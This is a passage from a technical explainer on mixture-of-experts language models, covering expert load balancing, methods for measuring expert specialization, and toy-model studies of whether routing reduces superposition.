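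Error was lower when the whole batch was better balanced, as the first two rows show, but higher when micro-batches were better balanced, by 4% with the standard loss and 3% with load-error injection. This increase fits the argument that local balancing interferes with specialization. However, half of the increase with the standard loss came from one programming benchmark, and each version was trained only once.

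The drop in performance also disappeared in a longer comparison. After 500 billion tokens, a version of load-error injection reduced the busiest expert's load in a micro-batch to 5.15 times the even load, compared with 6.14 times without it. Average accuracy was 48.6% with it and 48.3% without. Balance over the whole batch got worse, with the same ratio rising from 1.44 to 1.63. Each version was run only once, so the difference in accuracy could be due to chance.

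Even the exact method leaves local loads far from equal. An equal share in this model is 2.3% of tokens, so an expert with 6.38 times that share processes about 15% of a micro-batch.

The case for biases over losses is less settled than DeepSeek's adoption of them might suggest. Teng and colleagues trained models of two sizes with each method and averaged their scores on seven benchmarks:

| Total parameters | Standard loss | Bias only |
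| --- | --- | --- |
| 746 million | 54.0% | 50.8% |
| 10.3 billion | 66.3% | 64.3% |

The smaller model's bias-only score is the better of two results, one with a step size of 0.001 and one with 0.01. The larger model was tested only with 0.01, ten times DeepSeek's original value. The bias-only versions were baselines for a new method, and more tuning might have improved them. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that removing the loss improves a model.

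Teng and colleagues also argue that equal traffic doesn't make experts equally competent. Their method keeps the standard balancing loss but weights experts with high prediction losses more heavily in training. It scored 67.7% at the larger size. When they forced tokens to use experts the router had ranked in the middle, the increase in loss was 4.3% smaller than under standard training. Measures of domain specialization also improved, although the balancing loss was the same.

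### Reading an expert-load histogram

Running a model on a large sample of text and counting the tokens each expert receives in each layer shows how evenly the load is spread. Dividing each count by the even load, $kT/N$ for $T$ tokens, puts every layer on the same scale, with 1 as the even value. Each layer needs its own histogram because expert 5 in one layer is not the same expert as expert 5 in another. Yang (2025), in *Latent Prototype Routing*, plots a Qwen3-type model this way and finds that a few experts receive many more tokens than the rest.

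Small samples exaggerate imbalance. If a router picked 6 of 256 experts at random for each of 1,000 tokens, each expert would receive 23 tokens on average, with a standard deviation of about 5. The busiest expert would typically be more than 50% above the average. With a million tokens, the standard deviation falls to less than 1% of the average.

Neitemeier and colleagues measure imbalance with MaxVio, which is the busiest expert's load divided by the even load, minus one. Li uses the coefficient of variation, another common summary, which reflects the spread across all experts and is the standard deviation of the loads divided by their average. The coefficient is closely related to the standard loss, because $N\sum f_iP_i$ equals one plus the square of the coefficient when $f$ and $P$ are equal. The example with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 has a MaxVio of 1.8 and a coefficient of variation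 of 1.04.

MaxVio can be low even when some experts are never used. If one of 64 experts receives no tokens and the others split its share equally, MaxVio is only 0.016, while the coefficient of variation is 0.13. The number of experts with almost no tokens is therefore worth reporting separately.

The histogram also depends on the choice of text. Training balances the experts over the training mixture, so a histogram from legal documents alone may be very uneven in a healthy model. It helps to plot each kind of text separately, then all together in roughly the training proportions. If the combined histogram is even but the separate ones are not, the experts specialize by domain. If some experts stay near zero in every histogram, they are probably wasted. If every histogram is even, the experts may still specialize in something that occurs in all kinds of text, such as punctuation. Li likewise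 warns that even loads don't necessarily indicate useful specialization.

A chart of the load on each *processor* can't replace any of these. Open Source For You reports that K3's developers released a software library, MoonEP, that gives every processor the same amount of work, however uneven the routing is, by making extra copies of experts as needed. With such software, the processors can be perfectly balanced while some experts receive hardly any tokens. Such software also weakens the hardware argument for balancing every micro-batch, which could leave developers freer to let experts specialize.

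## Finding out what an expert specializes in

An uneven load histogram for legal text shows that some experts receive more legal tokens than others, but it doesn't show why. The router may be responding to the subject, words common in contracts, the grammar, or the tokens' positions in the document. To tell these apart, a researcher has to record each routing decision and compare the decisions with what chance would produce.

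### The procedure

The researcher runs the model on a varied sample of text. For each token and layer, they should record the selected experts, the token and its position, the next token, and the kind of text the token came from.

Let $p(u)$ be the share of all tokens that come from one kind of text $u$, and $p(u\mid E)$ the share of expert $E$'s tokens that do. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, measure an expert's preference by the ratio of the two:

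$$\frac{p(u\mid E)}{p(u)}=\frac{p(E\mid u)}{p(E)}$$

A value of 1 means no preference. The right-hand form compares the share of $u$'s tokens that reach the expert with the expert's share of all tokens, which is $k/N$ if the layer is balanced. In OLMoE, $k/N$ is 12.5%, so even an expert that processes every token of legal text has a ratio of only 8.

A skewed corpus can make an unspecialized expert look specialized if we don't compare the expert's tokens with the base rate in the corpus. In a hypothetical corpus of 10,000 tokens, most of them code, two experts each process 1,250 tokens.

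| | Code | Legal | Medical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens in the corpus | 7,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Tokens reaching expert A | 875 | 250 | 125 |
| Share of A's tokens | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| **Ratio for A** | **1.0** | **1.0** | **1.0** |
| Tokens reaching expert B | 700 | 100 | 450 |
| Share of B's tokens | 56% | 8% | 36% |
| **Ratio for B** | **0.8** | **0.4** | **3.6** |

Code is the largest part of what experts A and B each process, but neither specializes in it. Expert A processes an eighth of each type of text, while B processes a larger share of the medical text than of any other type.

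High ratios also arise by chance. Suppose an expert processes 500 tokens and 5% of the corpus is medical. If those tokens were chosen at random, an average of 25 would be medical, with a standard deviation of about 5. A ratio of 1.4, or 35 medical tokens, is therefore only about two standard deviations above average. A layer with 64 experts and 16 kinds of text has 1,024 such ratios, and about 20 would be that high by chance. Tokens from one document also tend to go to the same experts, which makes the real spread wider. The safest control keeps each expert's tokens and shuffles the labels between whole documents.

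Experiments that change the routing also need a random control. Xu and colleagues raised the router scores of the math experts they had found in vision models, which improved results on hard visual reasoning tasks by up to 3.17%. As a control, they gave the same boost to an equal number of randomly chosen experts in each layer.

A preference for a topic may still be a preference for its words. To check, one can predict how often a kind of text should reach the expert from its tokens alone:

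$$\hat p(E\mid u)=\sum_x p(x\mid u)\,p(E\mid x)$$

Here $p(x\mid u)$ is how common token $x$ is in that kind of text, and $p(E\mid x)$ is the share of all its occurrences that reach the expert. Suppose an expert takes 90% of equals signs and 10% of everything else. If equals signs make up 6% of code and 0.1% of legal text, the formula predicts that the expert gets 14.8% of code tokens and 10.1% of legal ones. Only a difference beyond this would suggest that topic or context affects routing. Replacing $x$ with word class or position gives the corresponding tests for syntax and position. Tokens that occur in only one kind of text can't show whether routing depends on the token or the topic, because their topic never varies.

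### Topic or token

Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, checked whether Mixtral's experts specialize by topic and found no obvious pattern. They used the Pile, a collection of text from many sources, and examined the first, middle and last of the model's 32 layers. Text from arXiv papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers was distributed among the eight experts in very similar ways. The only exception was a set of synthetic math problems, which had a slightly different distribution.

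The routing did show signs of depending on syntax. The word "self" in Python code often went to the same expert, and so did indentation. Consecutive tokens had the same first-choice expert about 14% of the time in the first layer and 24–28% in the middle layer, compared with 12.5% under random routing. Neighboring tokens are usually different words, so token identity doesn't easily explain the higher rate in the middle layer. That layer may have been responding to something the neighbors share.

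*OpenMoE* (2024) describes a model with 32 experts per layer and a much stronger link between routing and token identity. Domain and programming language made little difference to routing, but human language did. Text in simplified and traditional Chinese went disproportionately to the same two experts. The pattern was clearest for individual tokens. The fragment "ed" went to the same few experts whether it ended "preferred" or "led". The tokens sent most often to one expert included "have", "has" and "had", and those sent most often to another included "can", "will" and "would".

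The same analysis explains why Expert 21 processed an unusually large share of code and math without being a specialist in either. Its top tokens included the equals sign and the line break, which are common in both. The routing of tokens like "ed" settled very early in training and remained stable when the developers cut code from 52% to 20% of the training data.

Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024) found in *OLMoE* that experts specialize by domain as well as by vocabulary. In the first layer, one expert received nearly 100% of arXiv tokens, compared with a base rate of 12.5%. General web text was spread much more evenly across experts. Using the same measure on Mixtral, they found its experts close to their base rate of 25% for every domain, so the difference comes from the models.

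Vocabulary specialization is the share of a token's occurrences that go to one expert, $p(E\mid x)$. The table shows some experts from layer 7, counting only each token's first-choice expert, so the base rate is 1 in 64, or 1.6%.

| Expert | Tokens it received, with the share of their occurrences |
| --- | --- |
| 37 | Sunday (100%), Olympic (100%), Christmas (100%) |
| 7 | Jesus (98%), pray (81%), Lord (76%) |
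| 43 | Iraq (95%), Lebanon (90%), Egypt (86%) |
| 3 | brother (91%), daughter (78%), father (72%) |
| 23 | Therefore (55%), So (46%), But (38%) |

Muennighoff and colleagues required only ten occurrences of a token, so some of the 100% values may rest on very few cases. But the groups of tokens are easy to recognize, and they fit the domains where the experts are used most. Expert 3, which handles family words, was one of the busiest in its layer on books. Another expert, used heavily for both arXiv and GitHub text, tended to process units such as "GHz". Vocabulary specialization was stronger in later layers, where routing depended more on the token the model was about to predict than on the input token.

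Both papers suggest that Mixtral's developers made its experts from a single dense model, Mistral 7B. If so, the experts started out alike and may have stayed similar. Mixtral would then be a poor guide to models trained from scratch.

Even among models trained from scratch, the router's design can affect how much experts specialize. *ReMoE* (2024) compares two small models with eight experts per layer, one with ordinary top-k routing and one with ReMoE's ReLU router. The top-k model used most experts about equally in all six domains. In the ReLU model, one expert in the middle layer received more than half of the tokens from arXiv, GitHub and the programming forum StackExchange. Those sources share LaTeX and code symbols, so vocabulary could again explain this.

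### Context matters more in later layers

A router computes its scores by multiplying the token's vector $h$ by a matrix $P$. Tokens with similar vectors must therefore get similar scores:

$$\|Ph_i-Ph_j\|\le\|P\|\,\|h_i-h_j\|$$

In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) prove a tighter version of this bound and confirm the pattern in five models. In the first layer, a token's vector mostly reflects which token it is. Attention then mixes in information from the surrounding text, so routing should depend more on context in later layers. Wang et al. tested this on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI that selects 4 of 32 experts, by placing the word "apple" in an everyday text and in code. The experts selected in the two contexts overlapped heavily in the first layer and less in later ones.

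*Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation* (2026) reports a similar change. It compares several continuations of the same program and measures the overlap between two tokens as the number of experts they share divided by the number used by at least one of them. For different tokens, the overlap was about 0.09 in the first layer and 0.22 in layer 14, where it was 14 times what random selection would give.

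These results conflict with OpenMoE's finding that context hardly matters. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick think OpenMoE wasn't trained enough. The paper on code generation suggests that OpenMoE's analysis didn't separate the layers, but OpenMoE's developers say they looked at other layers and saw no significant differences. Insufficient training therefore seems the more likely explanation, although nobody has tested it by training OpenMoE for longer.

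The inequality only works in one direction, since two tokens with very different vectors can still get similar scores if the router's scores don't depend on what distinguishes them. So a shared expert is weak evidence that two tokens have anything recognizable in common.

A token's position may affect which expert it goes to, and this is easy to overlook. *On the Spatial Structure of Mixture-of-Experts in Transformers* (Bershatsky and Oseledets, 2025) trained a classifier about as simple as a router on the vectors entering OLMoE's first MoE layer. The classifier could tell whether a token was in the first or second half of a 256-token passage with 92% accuracy, and it picked the right sixteenth of the passage 42% of the time, against 6% by chance. This shows that information about position is available to the router, but not that the router uses it. If a sample contains short emails and long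 contracts, an expert that mostly receives early tokens could look like an email expert.

Several groups have also reported that a small set of experts handles most tokens in every domain, while a few others respond to particular subjects. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, who summarize this work, note that it used short benchmark questions, mostly under 200 tokens, and suggest that the common experts may reflect syntax the questions share. In their own tests, the model used nearly the same experts to read prompts with different meanings, but different experts once it started to write. Recording expert use only on prompts can therefore miss much of the specialization.

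*Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) tests a router designed to assign tokens by meaning, which compares each token's vector with a learned anchor for every expert. The experts specialized by meaning about as much as they did with standard routing. Their vocabularies were somewhat narrower, with a normalized entropy of 0.330 instead of 0.366, where zero means that an expert receives only one kind of token.

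### One expert, many unrelated features

Lasy and colleagues argue that it is a mistake to look for a single domain per expert. Text contains far more fine-grained topics and constructions than a layer has experts, so each expert has to handle several. Under their *superposed specialization hypothesis*, these are mostly unrelated, whereas the usual assumption is that they are related, such as anatomy, diseases and surgery in a medical expert. In their results, one expert responded to both C preprocessor directives and herbs and spices, and another to both medical conditions and electronic components.

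Interference is one of two reasons Lasy and colleagues give for expecting an expert to cover unrelated topics. Topics can share an expert with little interference if they rarely occur together, just as features can share a neuron. An expert can apply one transformation to herbs and another to preprocessor directives, since few tokens involve both. Diseases and surgery often occur together, so they would interfere if they shared an expert. However, related topics may also need similar computations, which would favor putting them in the same expert. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether experts group tokens by what they contain or by the processing they need.

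The second reason is load balancing. Balancing within small batches spreads each subject over all the experts, as in the earlier example with code and legal text. OLMoE's batches contain 4 million tokens, but *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) reports that OLMoE balanced each micro-batch separately, so the pressure to spread subjects out could still have been strong.

A proof by Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick supports the second argument. They write each token's vector as $\mu+\xi_i$, where all tokens share $\mu$ and $\xi_i$ varies at random. In this simplified setting, a router that nearly minimizes the balancing loss must give every expert almost the same score for $\mu$, so $\mu$ no longer affects which experts the router selects. In a batch about one subject, $\mu$ would presumably include the subject.

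To test their hypothesis, Lasy and colleagues used *sparse autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite a model's activation vector $x$ as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary:

$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{pre}}$$

Training makes $\hat x$ as close to $x$ as possible, while TopK keeps only the largest values in $z$. Ideally, each entry of $z$ then stands for one concept. The dictionary for OLMoE had 32,768 features, with 32 active per token.

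The cluster test has four steps:

1. For each expert, estimate how much each feature raises the expert's score relative to the cutoff for being selected. Rank the features by how much larger this effect is on tokens the expert receives than on other tokens, and keep the top 20. A feature can belong to only one expert.
2. Have a language model write a short description of each feature, based on the text that activates it most.
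3. Convert the descriptions to vectors and group them into about 50 clusters of similar meaning.
4. Count how many clusters the expert's 20 features fall into.

An expert with a single domain would have features in one cluster. The averages were 10.8 clusters for OLMoE and 11.3 for gpt-oss-20b, each in the deepest layer tested. If the 20 features were assigned at random to 50 clusters of equal size, they would occupy

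$$50\left[1-\left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^{20}\right]\approx16.6$$

so the experts are far from having a single topic, but their features are more closely related than a random selection.

The test assumes that the descriptions are accurate and that similar descriptions mean related features. The result also depends on the number of clusters, since even an expert that does specialize in medicine might have features in several of 50 clusters. The random figure assumes clusters of equal size. If five clusters held half of all the features, for example, randomly assigned features would occupy only 13.4 clusters, much closer to the measured values. Shuffling the features between experts would be a better control.

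The count also doesn't show how the features are distributed among the clusters. An expert with ten features about law and ten more on ten other subjects would span 11 clusters, the same as a typical expert in the results. The averages are therefore consistent with experts that have one main domain and several minor ones, though not with experts that respond to only one domain.

A second test reduces this worry, at least for broad domains. Lasy and colleagues passed about 10 million tokens from 16 parts of the Pile through gpt-oss-20b. For each expert, they divided the share of its tokens that came from each part by that part's share of all tokens. A few experts had high ratios for GitHub or arXiv, but most ratios were close to 1. If each kind of text had its own experts, most ratios would be near zero and a few would be very high.

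### How well descriptions predict routing

RouterInterp, the method the paper is named after, turns these features into a written description of each expert. A language model receives examples for up to 45 of the expert's features, including tokens on which the feature was active but the router chose other experts. It then describes when the router selects the expert. A second model uses the description to judge new passages, 15% of which contain tokens that went to the expert.

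The score is F1, which combines the share of "yes" answers that are correct with the share of true cases found. Always answering "yes" gives 0.26.

| Basis of the prediction | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| List of the expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| RouterInterp description | 0.49 | 0.60 |

Part of this gain comes from simply using a language model. For gpt-oss-20b, a language model that summarized frequent token pairs scored 0.42, as did one that read whole passages the expert had processed. RouterInterp improves on both by 18%, and on the token list by about 65% (57% in an earlier abstract of *RouterInterp* on the ICML conference site). Fewer than half of the "yes" answers based on the descriptions were correct for gpt-oss-20b, so the descriptions are useful but incomplete.

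The features predict routing much better than the descriptions do, although the test was different and covered single tokens. A simple classifier that used all the active features reached an F1 of 0.73 in the middle of gpt-oss-20b and 0.74 in OLMoE, compared with 0.30 and 0.56 for token identity alone. The higher token-only score in OLMoE helps to reconcile the earlier findings, because its routing does seem to depend more on individual tokens.

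In layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b, using only one active feature per token gave an F1 of 0.28, while using all 128 gave 0.79, so most routing decisions in that layer depend on several features together. The method's accuracy also depends on the quality of the autoencoder. In layer 16, where the autoencoder reconstructed activations worst, selecting the largest coordinates of the activation vector worked better than using the autoencoder's features.

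### Training experts to follow documents

EMO is a model that Wang, Bhagia and Min designed to specialize by subject without giving it any subject labels. They assumed that most of a document is about one thing, and made all its tokens share a limited pool of experts during training. For a document of $T$ tokens, the pool consists of the $d$ experts with the highest average router probability:

$$\mathcal D=\mathrm{Top}\text{-}d\left(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t\right)$$

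Each token then uses its top $k$ experts from the pool. Suppose there are four experts, with $d=2$ and $k=1$, and the averages for a document are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so the pool is experts 1 and 2. A token with probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.1 would normally use expert 3, but expert 3 isn't in the pool, so the token uses expert 1.

The pool size $d$ varied randomly between documents so that the model would work with any number of experts. Balancing had to cover many documents at once, because balancing across only a few conflicted with the shared pools and made training unstable.

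Wang, Bhagia and Min trained EMO and a standard MoE with the same architecture on a trillion tokens. Both have 14 billion parameters, use 1 billion per token, and have 127 routed experts and one shared expert in each layer. With all experts available, EMO did slightly worse on four of five tests:

| Test | Standard MoE | EMO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nine multiple-choice tests, average | 63.9 | 63.1 |
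| Five generation tests, average | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 13.9 | 12.0 |

The models differed much more when the researchers kept only the experts that a subject used most. With a quarter of the experts, EMO lost about 1 percentage point and the standard model lost about 10. With an eighth, EMO lost about 3 points and the standard model about 15. As few as five example questions were enough to choose the experts.

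They also grouped tokens by their router probabilities, using the first 100 tokens of 12,000 documents. The standard model's groups were categories such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles, while EMO's included health, news reporting and US politics. Tokens from the same document mostly fell into the same group, but the pool rule used in training encourages that directly. A comparison of 24 human-labeled domains showed that separate documents on related subjects also used similar experts. This is more telling because the pool rule never links one document to another.

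The paper lists micro-batch balancing among OLMoE's outdated features, so the standard model probably also balanced its experts over large batches. If so, wider balancing allows experts to specialize by subject but isn't enough to make them.

### Why the measures disagree

Several of these measures can accurately describe the same expert. Suppose an expert receives 125,000 of a million tokens, including all 2,000 weekday names and 6,000 of the 20,000 Spanish tokens.

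| Measure | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Share of weekday names that reach the expert | 100% |
| Ratio for Spanish | 2.4 |
| Weekday names as a share of its tokens | 1.6% |
| Spanish as a share of its tokens | 4.8% |

OLMoE's vocabulary measure rates this expert as perfectly specialized in weekdays, while the ratio makes it look like a Spanish expert. But nearly 94% of the tokens it processes are something else, and the cluster test would probably find many unrelated features in it. The vocabulary measure starts from a token and records where it is routed, while the others start from the expert or compare it with a base rate.

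Whether an expert looks specialized also depends on how broad the categories are. The parts of the Pile are so broad that an expert for dates or family words would look unspecialized in a comparison between them. Narrow categories can make almost any expert look specialized in something.

Scores for written descriptions of experts depend on the proportion of positive examples. Herbst, Wermter and Lee, who interpret experts as narrow task specialists, report F1 scores above 0.8 for most experts. However, they used equal numbers of positive and negative examples, so always answering "yes" would score 0.67.

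Finally, the experts used most for a subject may not be enough to handle it. The standard model in the EMO comparison lost 10 points even when it kept the quarter of its experts used most for each subject. Math questions also contain prepositions and articles, and if separate experts handle those words, a model without those experts can't process the question properly.

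## Testing in a small model whether routing reduces superposition

Nobody has a complete list of the features a language model uses, so tests on experts in real models rely on human labels or on the features a sparse autoencoder finds, and either can be wrong. In a toy model, researchers make up the features themselves, so they can measure the overlap between any two of them exactly from the weights. However, a toy model is a much simpler network than a language model.

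### The toy model and a prediction about routing

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress $n$ feature values into a shorter vector of length $m$ and then recover them. Each value $x_i$ is zero with a chosen probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network computes

$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b)$$

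Column $W_i$ is the direction in which the network stores feature $i$. Training minimizes $\sum_i I_i(x_i-x'_i)^2$, where the importance $I_i$ weights the error on feature $i$. When every feature was present on every input, the network stored the $m$ most important ones at right angles to each other and ignored the rest. When features were rare, it stored more than $m$ of them in overlapping directions.

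Elhage and colleagues also wrote that "we should expect MoE models to have less superposition". They reasoned that superposition saves neurons, but a model's real constraint is computation. In a dense model, more neurons mean more computation, because the model computes every neuron for every input. Yet a neuron for German text is no use on French text. If a model can skip it there, extra neurons add little computation, and there is less reason for features to share neurons. In the extreme case, only active neurons would require computation, and a model could split a polysemantic neuron into several dedicated ones without computing any more.

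Elhage and colleagues thought the extreme case was probably too optimistic. Top-k routing still computes every neuron in a selected expert, so the argument works only for neurons in different experts. They also noted that penalizing the activations in $h$ removes superposition from the toy model without a router, although the loss goes up.

### Adding a router to the toy model

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested the prediction by replacing the single network with $N$ smaller ones:

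1. They generate an input of $n$ features, most of them zero.
2. A router gives each expert a probability, keeps the $k$ highest and rescales them to add up to one.
3. Each selected expert $e$ compresses the whole input to $m$ numbers and reconstructs all $n$ features, using its own matrix $W^e$ and biases.
4. The output is the weighted sum of these reconstructions.
5. Training reduces the reconstruction error, weighted by importance.

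They measured superposition in two ways. *Feature dimensionality*, which comes from Elhage and colleagues, is the fraction of a dimension that a feature has to itself:

$$D_i^e=\frac{\|W_i^e\|^2}{\sum_j(\hat W_i^e\cdot W_j^e)^2}$$

Here $\hat W_i^e$ is $W_i^e$ scaled to length 1. The numerator is how strongly the expert stores feature $i$, and the denominator adds up how much every feature, including $i$, projects onto feature $i$'s direction. If an expert stores two features in one dimension, as +1 and −1, each has a dimensionality of $1/(1+1)=1/2$. A feature alone in a one-dimensional expert has $1/1=1$. Three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart, have $1/(1+\tfrac14+\tfrac14)=2/3$ each.

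In all three cases the values add up to the number of dimensions. Chaudhari and colleagues found that this is also approximately true of their trained models, both dense and routed. Routing therefore doesn't make the packing more efficient, but it can change how the features share the space.

The other measure is *features per dimension*:

$$\frac1k\sum_{e=1}^{N}p_e\,\frac{\|W^e\|_F^2}{m}$$

$\|W^e\|_F^2$ is the sum of the expert's squared weights. A fully stored feature contributes about 1, so the sum is roughly the number of features stored. The factor $p_e$ reflects how much the router uses the expert. A score above 1 means superposition. The two opposed features score 2 and the single feature scores 1.

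### What routing can gain in the simplest case

Suppose two features are each either 0 or 1, and each is independently present on 10% of inputs. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works out the first two rows below, and the same arithmetic gives the others.

| Design | Dimensions in total | Dimensions used per input | Dimensionality of the features | Average squared error |
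| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dense, stores one feature | 1 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0.10 |
| Dense, stores an opposed pair | 1 | 1 | ½ and ½ | 0.02 |
| Two experts, one active | 2 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 0.01 |
| Dense, stores both separately | 2 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 0 |

The opposed pair fails only when both features are present, which happens on 1% of inputs. The two values then cancel, and the network recovers neither. With two experts, the one that runs recovers its own feature but not the other.

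Routing therefore removes the overlap and does better than a dense model that does the same computation per input. But a dense model with the same total size also has no overlap, and it has no error. So whether routing reduces superposition depends on which of these dense models it is compared with.

### Results for models of equal total size

Chaudhari and colleagues first compared a dense model with six dimensions to a model with three experts of two dimensions each, with one expert active at a time. The inputs had 20 features, each present 10% of the time and each 70% as important as the one before. The dense model stored 10 features and the routed model stored 8, with far less interference among the routed model's features.

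The paper describes this as roughly the same number of features, but the difference matters for the comparison. Ten features in six dimensions is 1.67 per dimension, and eight is 1.33. A dense model with ten features could make up that difference by dropping its two least important ones, which have only 6% and 4% of the importance of the first. Some of the reduction in overlap therefore probably comes from storing fewer features.

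The routed model also had fewer dimensions available for each input. About a third of the inputs contained three or more features, but the selected expert had only two dimensions, so it had to store some of those features in overlapping directions or leave them out.

The main experiment used 100 equally important features, and each model had 20 dimensions in total. The last column below counts the experts' matrices and biases and the router's weights, following the paper's equations.

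| Experts | Dimensions per expert | Active experts | Active share | Dimensions used per input | Parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dense | 20 | – | 100% | 20 | 2,100 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 25% | 5 | 2,800 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 20% | 4 | 4,000 |
| 20 | 1 | 5 | 25% | 5 | 6,000 |

The dense model had the most features per dimension, and the number fell with each increase in the number of experts. The dense model also had the lowest loss at every level of feature sparsity, by about 0.03 to 0.08. This gap narrowed as the number of experts grew.

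Chaudhari and colleagues consider the gap negligible. If the loss sums the errors on all 100 features, as in the original toy model, a network that always outputs zeros would have a loss of about 3.3 when each feature is present 10% of the time. A gap of 0.08 is small by comparison. But the models are equal in size only if we ignore everything except the experts' matrices. With its biases and router included, the model with 20 experts has almost three times as many parameters as the dense one, which may partly explain why its loss came closer.

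The active share hardly changes across the three routed models, so the experiment tests the effect of splitting the same 20 dimensions among more, narrower experts. It doesn't test sparser routing, although the paper's abstract says that models with sparser routing are more monosemantic.

The formula for features per dimension may also exaggerate the trend. Chaudhari and colleagues describe $p_e$ both as the probability that the router uses expert $e$ and as the expert's average weight after rescaling. The formula divides by $k$, which gives a proper average for the probabilities because they add up to $k$, but makes the result too low for the weights, which already add up to 1.

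Suppose ten experts with two dimensions each store four features apiece, and the router uses two experts per input, all equally often. The true value is two features per dimension. With probabilities of 0.2, the formula gives

$$\tfrac12\times10\times0.2\times\tfrac42=2$$

With average weights of 0.1, it gives 1, which looks like no superposition. For the model with 20 experts and five active, the result would be too low by a factor of five. The dense model and the model with four experts avoid this problem because $k=1$, so the drop between them is the most reliable part of the result.

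### Whether the sharp transitions disappear

Elhage and colleagues had found that the way a dense toy model represents features can change abruptly. They gave the model one dimension for two features and varied the sparsity of both and the importance of the second. Depending on these values, the best network ignored the second feature, stored the two in opposite directions, or used the whole dimension for the second feature. They called the sharp transitions between these outcomes a phase change. The result gave them some hope that every model might have a regime with no superposition, if researchers could find a way to push it there.

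Chaudhari and colleagues repeated the experiment with two or three features and experts of one or two dimensions, increasing the number of experts from one to the number of features. Only one expert was active at a time. For each setting, they trained ten models and kept the one with the lowest loss. Dense models again showed the sharp boundaries. With two or more experts, most boundaries became gradual, and at medium sparsity some experts showed a mixture of all three outcomes. In one expert, the most important feature usually had its own dimension.

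If routed models really have no sharp transitions, there is less reason to hope that they can be pushed into a regime without superposition. But training may have blurred the transitions. Chaudhari and colleagues report that results varied more between neighboring settings as they added experts, which they attribute to unstable training. Elhage and colleagues could check the transitions in their models against an exact calculation of the best solution, but no such calculation exists for the routed models.

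Elhage and colleagues varied a feature's importance by changing how much errors on it counted in the loss, while Chaudhari and colleagues multiplied the feature's value. A larger value also affects the router's scores, so it can change which expert runs.

These experiments hold the computation per input constant, so each additional expert adds storage. With two one-dimensional experts, each of the two features can have its own dimension, as in the third row of the earlier table. This setup is a fair test of the original prediction, which was about what a model can do with a fixed amount of computation. But both the additional dimensions and the routing reduce overlap.

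It is also unclear whether the models were trained with a load-balancing loss. The revised paper says that the phase experiments used one, but it also lists as a limitation that none of the models did. This could affect the results, because a router that sends every input to one expert turns the model into a small dense one. In an example from Chaudhari and colleagues with two features and three one-dimensional experts, the model that sent every input to one expert had a loss of 0.08, while the one that used all three had a loss of 0.025.

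In the better model, one expert handled inputs with only the first feature, another handled those with only the second, and the third handled those with both. The third expert has a single dimension, so it can't store the two features separately. Good routing can therefore lower the loss while leaving an expert polysemantic.

### How many features get a dimension of their own

The results of the paper's largest experiment are less favorable to routing. Chaudhari and colleagues trained 100 models, each with 100 features and ten experts of ten dimensions. With ordinary random starting weights, 461 of the 1,000 experts stored no feature monosemantically, 387 stored one, and 152 stored two or more. On average, each ten-dimensional expert stored about 0.7 features monosemantically.

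Each of these models has 100 dimensions in total, enough for a dense model to store all 100 features without overlap. The routed models can't do this because each input can use only the selected expert's ten dimensions but may contain any combination of features. When Chaudhari and colleagues set the router's starting weights so that each expert began with its own group of features, the average rose to only about 1.0.

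An appendix to the paper describes a routed model with no superposition. If no input contains more than $a$ features and every expert has at least $a$ dimensions, the model can have a separate expert for every combination of $a$ features. A linear router could easily choose the right expert by adding up the values of each expert's features and picking the highest total. The obstacle is the number of experts, which is 190 for 20 features with at most two per input, and about 75 million for 100 features with at most five.

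### Less overlap doesn't make neurons readable

Chaudhari and colleagues define a monosemantic feature as one that lines up with a single neuron, but their measures don't test this. The experts apply no activation function to $h$, so one could rotate the hidden vector and adjust the weights to match without changing the model's outputs. Elhage and colleagues point this out for the original toy model.

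If two features are stored at right angles, each on its own neuron, rotating them by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features. The features' directions are still perpendicular, so each feature still has a dimensionality of 1, but neither neuron is monosemantic. This can't happen in an expert with a single dimension, because there is nothing to rotate.

An activation function can make features line up with neurons, because it acts on each neuron separately. When Elhage and colleagues applied a ReLU to the hidden vector, many neurons stored just one feature, though more neurons became polysemantic as the features became rarer. A routed version of that network would be a better test of readability, since real experts also have activation functions.

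Storing features is also easier than computing with them. The toy experts only reproduce their input, whereas a feed-forward layer in a language model computes new features from old ones. Shi and colleagues review proofs that, for certain families of tasks, a network that can compute every task in the family needs more width than a layer that only stores the answers.

### How far the result carries over

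The toy features occur independently, which may make routing look less useful than it is. Elhage and colleagues' argument depends on features coming in groups, such as those for German and French text, so that a router can safely leave out whole blocks of neurons. With independent features, any input may need every expert. But real routers don't necessarily divide features into such groups, since Lasy and colleagues found many unrelated topics within single experts.

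Shi and colleagues' survey found no direct empirical test of the prediction that routing reduces superposition, and there seems to be no independent replication of the toy experiments. The nearest evidence from language models is indirect. *The Expert Strikes Back*, by Herbst, Wermter and Lee, used probes on trained models and found expert neurons less polysemantic than dense ones.

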